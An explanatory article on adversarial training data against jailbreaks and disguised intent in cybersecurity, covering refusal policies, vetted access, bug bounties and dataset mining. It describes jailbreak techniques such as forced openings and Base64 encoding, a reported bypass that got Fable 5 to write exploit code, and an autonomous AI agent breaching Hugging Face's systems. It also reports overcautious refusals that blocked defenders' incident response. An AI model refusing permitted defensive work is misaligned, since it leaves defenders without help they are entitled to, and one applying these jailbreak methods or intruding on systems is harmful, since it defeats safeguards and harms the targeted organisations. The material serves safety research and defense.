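# Adversarial safety training data against jailbreaks and disguised intent in cybersecurity, and its limits for open-weight models

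## What adversarial safety data is for

Adversarial safety data is a collection of attempts to misuse a language model, each paired with the response the model should give or a label marking the attempt as harmful. Developers train models on these examples so the models decline harmful requests even when someone has reworded them or presented them as legitimate work. They hold some examples back to test whether the training succeeded. A cybersecurity set might contain a plain request for help breaking into a company's network, the same request in a roundabout form, and a question from an administrator who wants to protect such a network. The administrator's question, which should get a full answer, is a harmless look-alike, meaning a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one in wording or form.

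Cybersecurity is a hard domain for this work because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the first step of a breach. Requests whose answers help both sides are called dual-use, and a model that refuses them all is of little use to network defenders.

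### How a model learns to refuse

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. The developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. The resulting base model has learned both offensive and defensive security knowledge wherever the text contained it.

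Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer rewards the better ones, often using a second model trained to predict human ratings. Refusal training is the part of post-training that applies these methods to requests the developer wants declined. The model learns to copy example refusals or is rewarded for refusing.

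Companies seldom publish details of their safety training, but open projects do. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, followed Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe. It mixes safety examples with ordinary instruction data during supervised fine-tuning, then trains the model on preferred and rejected answers. According to Linder and colleagues, commercial developers usually start with a detailed written policy on what to refuse. People and models then produce training examples from that policy.

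*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early public dataset of attacks on an AI assistant. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to provoke the assistant into harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming. At each turn the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attacks on several versions of the assistant. One version had only a prompt to steer it towards harmless answers, and Anthropic used the comparisons from attacks on that version to train a scoring model, which supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. The researchers found that a model could score well on harmlessness simply by being unhelpful, so they trained the scoring model to judge helpfulness too. They observed no attacks that asked for harmful code, although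 the models had trained partly on Python. They did not know what expertise the workers had, and thought that a group with more domain experts might have tried such attacks.

### Form and purpose

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training or safeguards should have prevented. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who wants an answer to a prompt P, which the model has learned to refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack works if the model's response to P′ answers P. A jailbreak variant is a reworded, recombined or translated form of a known jailbreak. Variants matter because training a model against one exact prompt does not necessarily protect it against the next wording.

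Disguised intent is a harmful purpose hidden behind an innocent-looking request or a false account of who is asking and why. The wording itself may contain no trick, as when someone falsely claims to be checking their own employer's systems. Linder and colleagues showed that such framing can change whether a model complies. They used two requests that differed only in their preamble and asked for identical actions, including searching cloud storage for credentials and deleting the activity logs. Three frontier models refused one request and carried out the other.

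What a training example can teach depends on whether the attacker disguises a request's form or its purpose. With a jailbreak, the right response follows from the underlying request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore train models to treat the wrapped request exactly as they would treat the direct one. With disguised intent, the right response depends on whether the person is telling the truth, which the text does not show, because an honest security tester could type the same words. Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably deduce intent from the request alone, and propose judging the request's technical content instead.

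Jailbreaks and disguised intent often occur together. One example from Han and colleagues is a request for a phone scammer's dialogue, presented as a scene for a film. The film framing changes the form of the request and also gives an innocent reason for it.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work on models with extensive safety training. They tested these explanations on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming material.

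The first explanation is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. One such attack tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful opening. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. Refusals very rarely follow such an opening in pre-training text, so the model then tends to answer the request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of requests under this attack, but to only 6% when the required opening was just a greeting. This difference supports the explanation for GPT-4, though Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers under either version.

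The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest case is Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding in pre-training and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when both the request and the answer were encoded. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not fix such weaknesses by themselves, because GPT-4's greater ability created this one.

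The percentages describe models from 2023. Many leading models now resist most of the familiar techniques, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although people keep finding new ones. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the two explanations, but they remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood.

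Adversarial data addresses the second problem fairly directly. If the model has never seen a refusal for a certain format, language or style of request, the developer can add examples that pair such requests with refusals. Public safety datasets long contained few of these examples, and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced a large collection of jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes to address the shortage. Developers hope the model will generalize beyond the examples, and Han and colleagues found some evidence that it can. They trained three small models on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbroken versions, then tested them on 100 different requests. In about 99% of cases, the three models resisted an attacking model that had been trained specifically to defeat each of them. This is a strong result, but it covers only one attacker, with a fixed amount of training, and requests from the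 same benchmark.

Competing objectives are harder to fix with data. Wei and colleagues point out that the training objective used for GPT-4's predecessors includes terms that keep the model close to its pre-trained state, so safety is always one goal among several. More examples can shift the balance for the situations they cover. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it, but for each of the 32 requests some other attack succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless control question posed in the same role play, which suggests that the training had taught it to avoid the format as well as the harm.

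Gaps in the data may not fully explain which jailbreaks work, because models with the same pre-training text and the same safety examples can still differ in which prompts they fail on. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models of one billion parameters each, measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt, and correlated these rates between models. Two models that shared a pre-training run and differed only in the order of their post-training examples correlated at 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models were pre-trained on the same text from different random seeds, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the text also differed. At least in models this small, chance in pre-training therefore partly determines which jailbreaks work, and a developer cannot assume that the jailbreaks that worked best on one model are the ones to worry about in the next.

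Developers of almost all state-of-the-art models train them on adversarial data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also describes a "cat and mouse" game, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Claude's refusal of the harmless question shows why a single score is not enough. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful help. Testers report over-refusal as the share of legitimate requests that the model declines.

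Suppose a tester sends a model 200 attacks and 300 legitimate requests. If eight attacks succeed and the model refuses 30 of the legitimate requests, its attack success rate is 4% and its over-refusal rate is 10%. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%, but its over-refusal rate would be 100% and it would be useless for legitimate work.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured over-refusal in 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cybersecurity competition in which every participant was defending a system. The models refused 291 times (12.2%), with rates ranging from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one built with a focus on safety. Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal. Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts that had the same meaning but lacked those words.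 An attacker could probably get harmful requests past a model that reacts to vocabulary this way by leaving those words out.

One weakness of the attack success rate is that it depends on who decides what counts as harmful help. Researchers often leave this to a judge model, a language model that assesses each answer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same answers from two models to eight automated evaluators, including judge models and simple searches for refusal phrases. One human annotator's labels gave success rates of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. In Wei and colleagues' study, no single attack broke GPT-4 on more than 94% of the 32 requests, but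 the figure was 100% when they counted a request as broken if any of 28 attacks worked. The 4% in the example above is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who judged the answers and how many attempts each request received.

### Sending requests and holding the weights

All the attacks so far assume an outsider who can only type. Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker uses a chat interface and can neither see the model's weights nor change the developer's standing instructions to it. Someone using a hosted model, which people can reach only through its developer's servers, is in roughly this position. The developer of a hosted model has other defenses besides refusal training. It can log requests, close abusive accounts, and replace the model overnight when a new jailbreak appears. It can also run a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers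 and blocks some of them.

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Its user needs no permission to send a request, and nobody else sees the answer. A classifier that the developer supplies with the model works only if the user chooses to run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer who releases such a model can no longer control access to it, see how people use it, or withdraw it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one stays in circulation. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the open-weight developer Z.AI, weigh these losses against the benefits to defenders, who can adapt the model and run it on their own machines, close to sensitive data.

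Some hosted services fall in between. They let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) without giving them the weights, and the developer can still inspect the examples and the resulting model.

Adversarial data offers less protection for open-weight models because someone who holds the weights does not need a jailbreak. Refusal is a learned tendency stored in those weights, and experiments on open-weight models have confirmed that further training can weaken it. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident. The largest models are somewhat protected because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and skill, which Tse and colleagues think concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

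## Deciding which cybersecurity requests to refuse

Before labeling training examples, a developer needs a written policy on which requests the model should refuse. Suppose someone asks for code that demonstrates a known flaw in a web server. One annotator might label the request an attack, because the code would also work against a stranger's server, while another might label it routine testing. If both labels end up in the training set, the model is trained both to refuse and to comply with nearly identical requests. Testers also need the policy, because they can't count an answer as harmful help, or a refusal as over-refusal, without knowing what the model should have done.

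A refusal policy is hard to write for cybersecurity because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder wants to repair it or use it. Even repairing a flaw can help attackers. As Anthropic points out, people can sometimes build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from a public vulnerability report or a security patch.

### Anthropic's four categories

In early July 2026, Anthropic published its cybersecurity policy for Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public in June. The policy covers the model's safety classifiers, which Anthropic trains to distinguish four categories of request.

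| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; malware development | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; security assessments of industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
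| Benign use | Debugging; incident response; malware reverse engineering | Allow, and regard any block as a probable mistake |

Anthropic decided which uses to prohibit by comparing what attackers and defenders gain from them. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, is an easy case because defenders have little use for it. Other cases are harder. For instance, defenders regularly test their protections by trying to evade antivirus software and move data out of a network. Anthropic still prohibits help with both because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

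Security professionals make high-risk dual-use requests as part of their daily work. In a penetration test, a client hires someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The tester imitates an attacker, so their requests look like an attacker's. Anthropic holds that the only difference is who is doing the work and with what authorization. It could not reliably establish either for the general public, so it blocked all high-risk dual-use requests on Fable 5.

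People use low-risk activities more for defense than for attack, and benign activities offer almost no opportunity for abuse. Still, the boundaries can be so fine that an annotator could hardly guess them without the written policy. For example, the policy treats reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to see how it works) as benign but prohibits debugging it. An analyst should get an answer when asking what a broken section of a virus was supposed to do, but not when asking how to repair it.

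Labelers also need to know what the policy leaves out. Phishing emails that deliver malware are prohibited, but Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams with no malware or other cyber element. Anthropic handles some of the excluded topics with separate classifiers. It also expects to move items between categories as it learns from real use, and each move would make some existing labels wrong.

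The policy draws most of these lines according to the activity requested, which resembles the proposal by Linder and colleagues to judge a request by its technical content. The exception is the high-risk category, where Anthropic would like the answer to the same request to depend on who is asking.

### Flaws that only the strongest models can find

Anthropic puts vulnerability finding in two of the categories. It counts as low-risk dual use if other models or tools can already find the flaw, and as high-risk dual use if it is what Anthropic calls high-uplift. Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools provide, so high-uplift finding means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find.

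Anthropic reasons that if many public models can find a flaw, attackers can find it without Fable 5, so blocking the request mainly stops defenders from fixing it. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, an attacker who gets the answer learns something they could not have learned from another model. Anthropic also cites a long-held view among security researchers that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It does not apply this argument to exploits, and blocks the model from generating them automatically.

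This standard is relative, which makes building a dataset awkward. The same request may count as high-uplift in July and low-risk by December if a competitor releases a better model in between. Anthropic's draft jailbreak severity scale measures an attacker's gain in the same relative way. Applying the standard also requires running other models on the code to see what they find, so an annotator can't label a request just by reading it.

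A dispute in June shows the standard in use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

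By the uplift standard, the bypass had given attackers almost no help, and Anthropic described it as a borderline case. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a large stake in the dispute, but the company named the models it compared, and most of them were public. The episode suggests that political pressure, as well as written policy, can affect which requests a model refuses.

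### The safety margin and the base rate

No classifier sorts borderline requests perfectly, so the developer has to choose which mistakes to prefer. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, knowing that this blocks some that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin. The margin includes many low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

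The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier tends to unlock requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm, while dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case.

When the share of harmful requests, called the base rate, is low, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes even if it is rarely wrong overall. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 95% of its 20,970 blocks are mistakes, although it handles about 98% of all requests correctly. Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

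A wider margin blocks more legitimate requests for each extra harmful request it stops. Suppose the developer adjusts the filter to catch 99.9% of harmful requests, and the share of legitimate requests it blocks rises to 5%. The filter then stops nine more harmful requests than before and blocks 29,970 more legitimate ones, or 3,330 for each extra harmful request. That could be worth it if one of the nine would have led to the shutdown of a hospital's network, but clearly not if all nine were for nuisance scripts. The developer therefore has to consider how much harm a missed request could do, as well as the error rates, when setting the margin.

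Better training data can reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked without letting more harmful requests through. If the filter still caught 99% of harmful requests but blocked only 0.2% of legitimate ones, mistaken blocks would fall from 19,980 to 1,998, though they would still make up two thirds of all blocks.

These numbers are invented, and public figures for real services are less specific. SecurityWeek reported at Fable 5's launch that at least 95% of sessions ran without triggering any of the model's safety blocks, which covered biology as well as cybersecurity. In the other sessions, Fable 5 handed over to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a mistaken block often meant a weaker answer rather than a refusal. The 95% figure averages over all users, and most users of a general assistant never ask about exploits, so security professionals would have triggered the blocks much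 more often.

Developers can also narrow a margin as they gain experience with it. Anthropic later did this for Fable 5's biology classifier and expected the classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### What over-refusal costs defenders

In the competition data from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models mistakenly refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. Both rates were far above average, while the models refused no requests about log analysis. Defenders therefore lost the most help on tasks that matter during an attack. The exact rates may not apply to current systems, because the three models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague, generic advice as refusal.

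Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition, compared with 11.6% of requests without such an explanation. The requests with explanations may have been more sensitive, so the researchers reran them with the explanations removed, and refusals fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign because attackers often make them falsely.

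The study also suggests that models respond to a prompt's meaning, not just to forbidden words. The researchers tried to predict refusals and scored their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on offensive terms and statements of authorization scored only 0.572, while those based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a prompt's meaning, scored 0.827. The models seemed to refuse requests that were close in meaning to an attack, as requests for defensive work often are.

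A breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how decisions about refusals can matter in an emergency. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to get into the company's systems, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the timeline from the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events and work out which credentials the intruder had touched.

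Hugging Face's staff first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said refused a large part of the work. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

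Anthropic had put log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering on its benign list earlier that month. At least for Fable, these blocks look like mistakes under that policy, and they show how far a classifier can depart from the written policy behind it. The requests were probably among the hardest defensive requests to classify, because they consisted largely of genuine attack material.

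Hugging Face complained that its investigators had run into safeguards while the attacker had faced none. It suspected that the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. But OpenAI's own models, including one it had not yet released, had carried out the intrusion, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported five days later. The incident is therefore poor evidence about which models criminals use, but good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

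By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, not just one company's, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### Vetted access

When the right answer depends on who is asking, a developer can offer vetted access to a hosted model, checking users in advance and giving approved ones help that it refuses to everyone else. Vetting could also justify a less strict filter for these users by making harmful requests rarer. If vetting cut harmful requests in the earlier example from 1,000 to 10 per million, the same filter would stop about 10 harmful requests and block nearly 20,000 legitimate ones.

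OpenAI runs such a program, called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate safeguards that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work. One of these is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to do better at tasks such as exploit development and to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests.

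OpenAI measured the difference on an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Removing the outer screening made almost no difference on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse, and OpenAI had to train a different model to change that. OpenAI chose the requests and measured only how often a model complied, so the test doesn't show how many mistaken refusals an ordinary defender would avoid. Daybreak Blue may help much more with routine incident response than the half-point gain suggests.

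One of OpenAI's published example prompts requests a tool that bypasses the protected password storage on a Mac, with no reason given and no mention of authorization. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without the extra safeguards. OpenAI has already checked the identity of GPT-5.6-Cyber's users, required a legal statement about how they will use the model, and restricted them to approved uses, so the model's response does not have to depend on inferring the purpose from the wording.

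Those checks can still fail, because an approved employee might lie or a thief might take over an approved account. OpenAI therefore monitors use, and it required individual members to adopt hardware security keys from September 2026. It also acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from the models' unintended behavior.

Anthropic has similar arrangements. Its Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic first released it to a small group of trusted partners through a program called Project Glasswing. The company also offers vetted organizations reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a further option, which shares the model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. A business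 customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask Mythos 5 to write exploits for those flaws. This avoids much of the guesswork about intent, but it supports only the tasks Anthropic has built in.

The main objection to vetted access is that it favors large and well-connected defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new center of power in which AI companies help decide who can use the most advanced tools. Before Fable 5's release, only about 200 organizations had access to Mythos, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Anthropic planned to give priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. That order is sensible if places are scarce, but it gives a small town's IT department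 low priority. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

Approved users may have to wait for access again each time a new model is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, in November 2026 and rated its hacking abilities Critical, up from High. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that the model went first to a select group within Daybreak Red, with the rest of that tier to follow.

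OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to widen access. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organizations, and its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Credits make the models cheaper, but a small team still has to know about the program and win approval before an attack begins. Hugging Face could fall back on GLM-5.2 during an incident because it had the staff and machines to run the model. A small hospital without that staff and hardware would have to rely on the public models, with the safety margin in place.

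## Collecting jailbreaks and producing variants

Once a developer has a refusal policy, they need examples of attempts to get around it. Published collections draw on hired testers, outside researchers rewarded for successful jailbreaks, reports of real incidents, ordinary users' conversations, and language models that write attacks automatically. These sources differ widely in cost and in the attacks they provide, so a developer will usually want more than one.

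### Hired testers and their instructions

Skilled testers can invent attacks that no existing collection contains, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red teaming as critical for finding new kinds of attack. However, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual testing as slow and expensive, and adds that testers can be inconsistent and overlook some attacks. Expert collections therefore tend to be small. For example, FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety, has 500 prompts, according to *Self-ReSET* (2026). Crowdworkers are cheaper, so their collections can be much larger, but they may lack the expertise for specialist attacks, as Ganguli and colleagues suspected of their own crowdworkers.

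Testers may also know little about what real users do. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 red-teamers, found that they rarely considered users' perspectives and often began work just before a product's release. Eleven of them had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

Testers' findings also depend on what they are asked to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and identified 13 ways they differ. Instructions range in length from a single sentence to several hundred words, and in detail from category-by-category definitions of harm to no definition at all.

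The researchers then used a simulation to measure the effect of such differences. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including the set from Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, and had a language model adapt each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against each of five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

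Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Medium-length instructions had the lowest success rate, 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. The effect of detail depended on the subject. On GLM-5.2, for instance, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% when the instructions named one specific harm, apparently because the more direct requests triggered refusals.

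On average, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The number of successful attacks a developer finds in some area therefore depends on its instructions as well as its model. The instructions may also help explain why Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for harmful code.

The simulation used no human testers, and none of its three kinds of harm was cybersecurity. The results for examples and definitions are the least certain, because these came with the original five sets of instructions and the results could reflect something else about those sets. The researchers varied the kind of harm and the level of detail directly, and they saw the same main patterns when they repeated the work with a frontier model as attacker and as target.

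### Paying for successful jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders only for results. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a one-week contest in February 2025 in which participants tried to get Claude to answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000. Anthropic paid an average of $13,750 per winning team, or about 18 cents per chat, not counting its staff's time.

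Anthropic now also runs a standing programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of requests. It covers only biological threats, so it contributes little to a cybersecurity collection. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to publish even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, while Anthropic may use whatever they submit to develop its models. Some of the strongest attacks therefore never reach public datasets. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another programme, in which researchers attacked safety classifiers that the company had not yet deployed, so that it could fix weaknesses before release.

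In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its draft severity scale grades a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A collection that stores severity scores therefore also needs to store the date of each score.

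Rewards work well for collecting rare, valuable jailbreaks. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in response to a single report from Amazon. But researchers have little reason to submit minor jailbreaks if only major ones pay. A few dozen excellent reports are also too few to form a training set, so the developer still has to produce variants of them.

### Starting from real incidents

Incident reports can point a developer to harms that its testers did not think of. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, September 2026) builds test prompts from the AIAAIC repository, a public record of incidents and controversies involving AI. The system retrieves an incident, and a language model writes new harmful requests based on it, changing the wording but keeping the harmful purpose. Automatic checks then confirm that each prompt is on topic, that the source supports its label and that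 it is good enough to use. Three small models attempt the prompts, and the system uses their results to avoid writing requests that every model handles easily in the next round.

Five well-known models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4 and a version of Gemini 3, refused fewer than 70% of the new prompts, although each had scored at least 93% on an older set of safety tests. These results probably overstate the problem, because the final selection deliberately favours prompts on which models fail or disagree. The older score also mixes two kinds of test, averaging seven that measure whether models refuse harmful requests with two that measure whether their answers contain harmful language. Model rankings based on that average had almost no correlation with rankings on the new benchmark (-0.016, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship), but the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation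 of 0.670. The older refusal tests therefore still rank models fairly well, even if they make the models look safer than they are on unfamiliar requests.

Incident reports cover only what someone noticed, and they usually describe what happened without giving the exact words someone typed, so the language model has to invent the wording. It is also unclear how much of the safety set in SSP-Bench is based on incidents, because the main text gives the incident repository as its source, but an appendix says the same step drew on existing red-teaming collections.

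### Mining users' conversations

Records of real conversations contain the exact wording of jailbreaks. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) is the best-documented attempt to turn these records into training data. Its method, WildTeaming, has four stages.

1. **Mining.** The researchers started with two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and took single-turn exchanges that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained model and kept those that drew a harmful answer, which removed most of the plain requests and left nearly 17,000 prompts.
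2. **Grouping.** They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then went through the full set, separating each underlying request from the tactics around it and describing any new ones. It found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped by meaning into roughly 5,700 clusters. Role play, fictional settings and coded language were among the common themes.
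3. **Combining.** A language model rewrote plain harmful requests using random selections of the tactics.
4. **Filtering.** Two classifiers discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or no longer asked for anything harmful.

The mined prompts averaged 6.3 tactics each, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 requests from HH-RLHF, a public dataset the paper credits to Ganguli and colleagues. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF do seem to have asked more plainly than determined users, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had already filtered plain prompts out of the mined set. A set of 666 jailbreak templates from another source averaged 6.6 tactics per prompt, slightly more than the prompts mined from conversations, so the conversations' main advantage was their number.

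Mining published conversations takes little work, but it can find only the attacks they contain. WildTeaming also missed any attack that the moderation tool missed. The researchers acknowledge that the two collections may not reflect everything real users try. Someone planning a serious break-in also has little reason to use a service that publishes its users' chats.

The researchers used the method to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with desired responses.

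| Type of prompt | Pairs | Desired response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harmful request | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Direct harmless look-alike | 50,050 | Answer |
| Harmful request in jailbreak form | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Harmless request in jailbreak form | 78,706 | Answer |

Language models wrote almost all of the data. GPT-4 produced the direct requests, GPT-4 and Mixtral turned them into jailbreaks, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. Each harmful jailbreak is paired with the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the direct version of the same request. The harmless prompts are included to limit over-refusal. The harmful ones cover 13 categories in four groups: malicious uses, harmful language, misinformation and privacy. No group is dedicated to cybersecurity, so a developer working on it would need to add their own cybersecurity requests.

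### What "4.6x" measures

The paper reports that WildTeaming found up to 4.6 times more "diverse and successful" attacks than earlier methods. The comparison used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each method had 30 tries per request. The researchers calculated how often each method found at least one successful attack, at least two distinct ones, and so on up to five, and averaged the five rates. They counted attacks as distinct if their similarity in meaning scored below 0.75.

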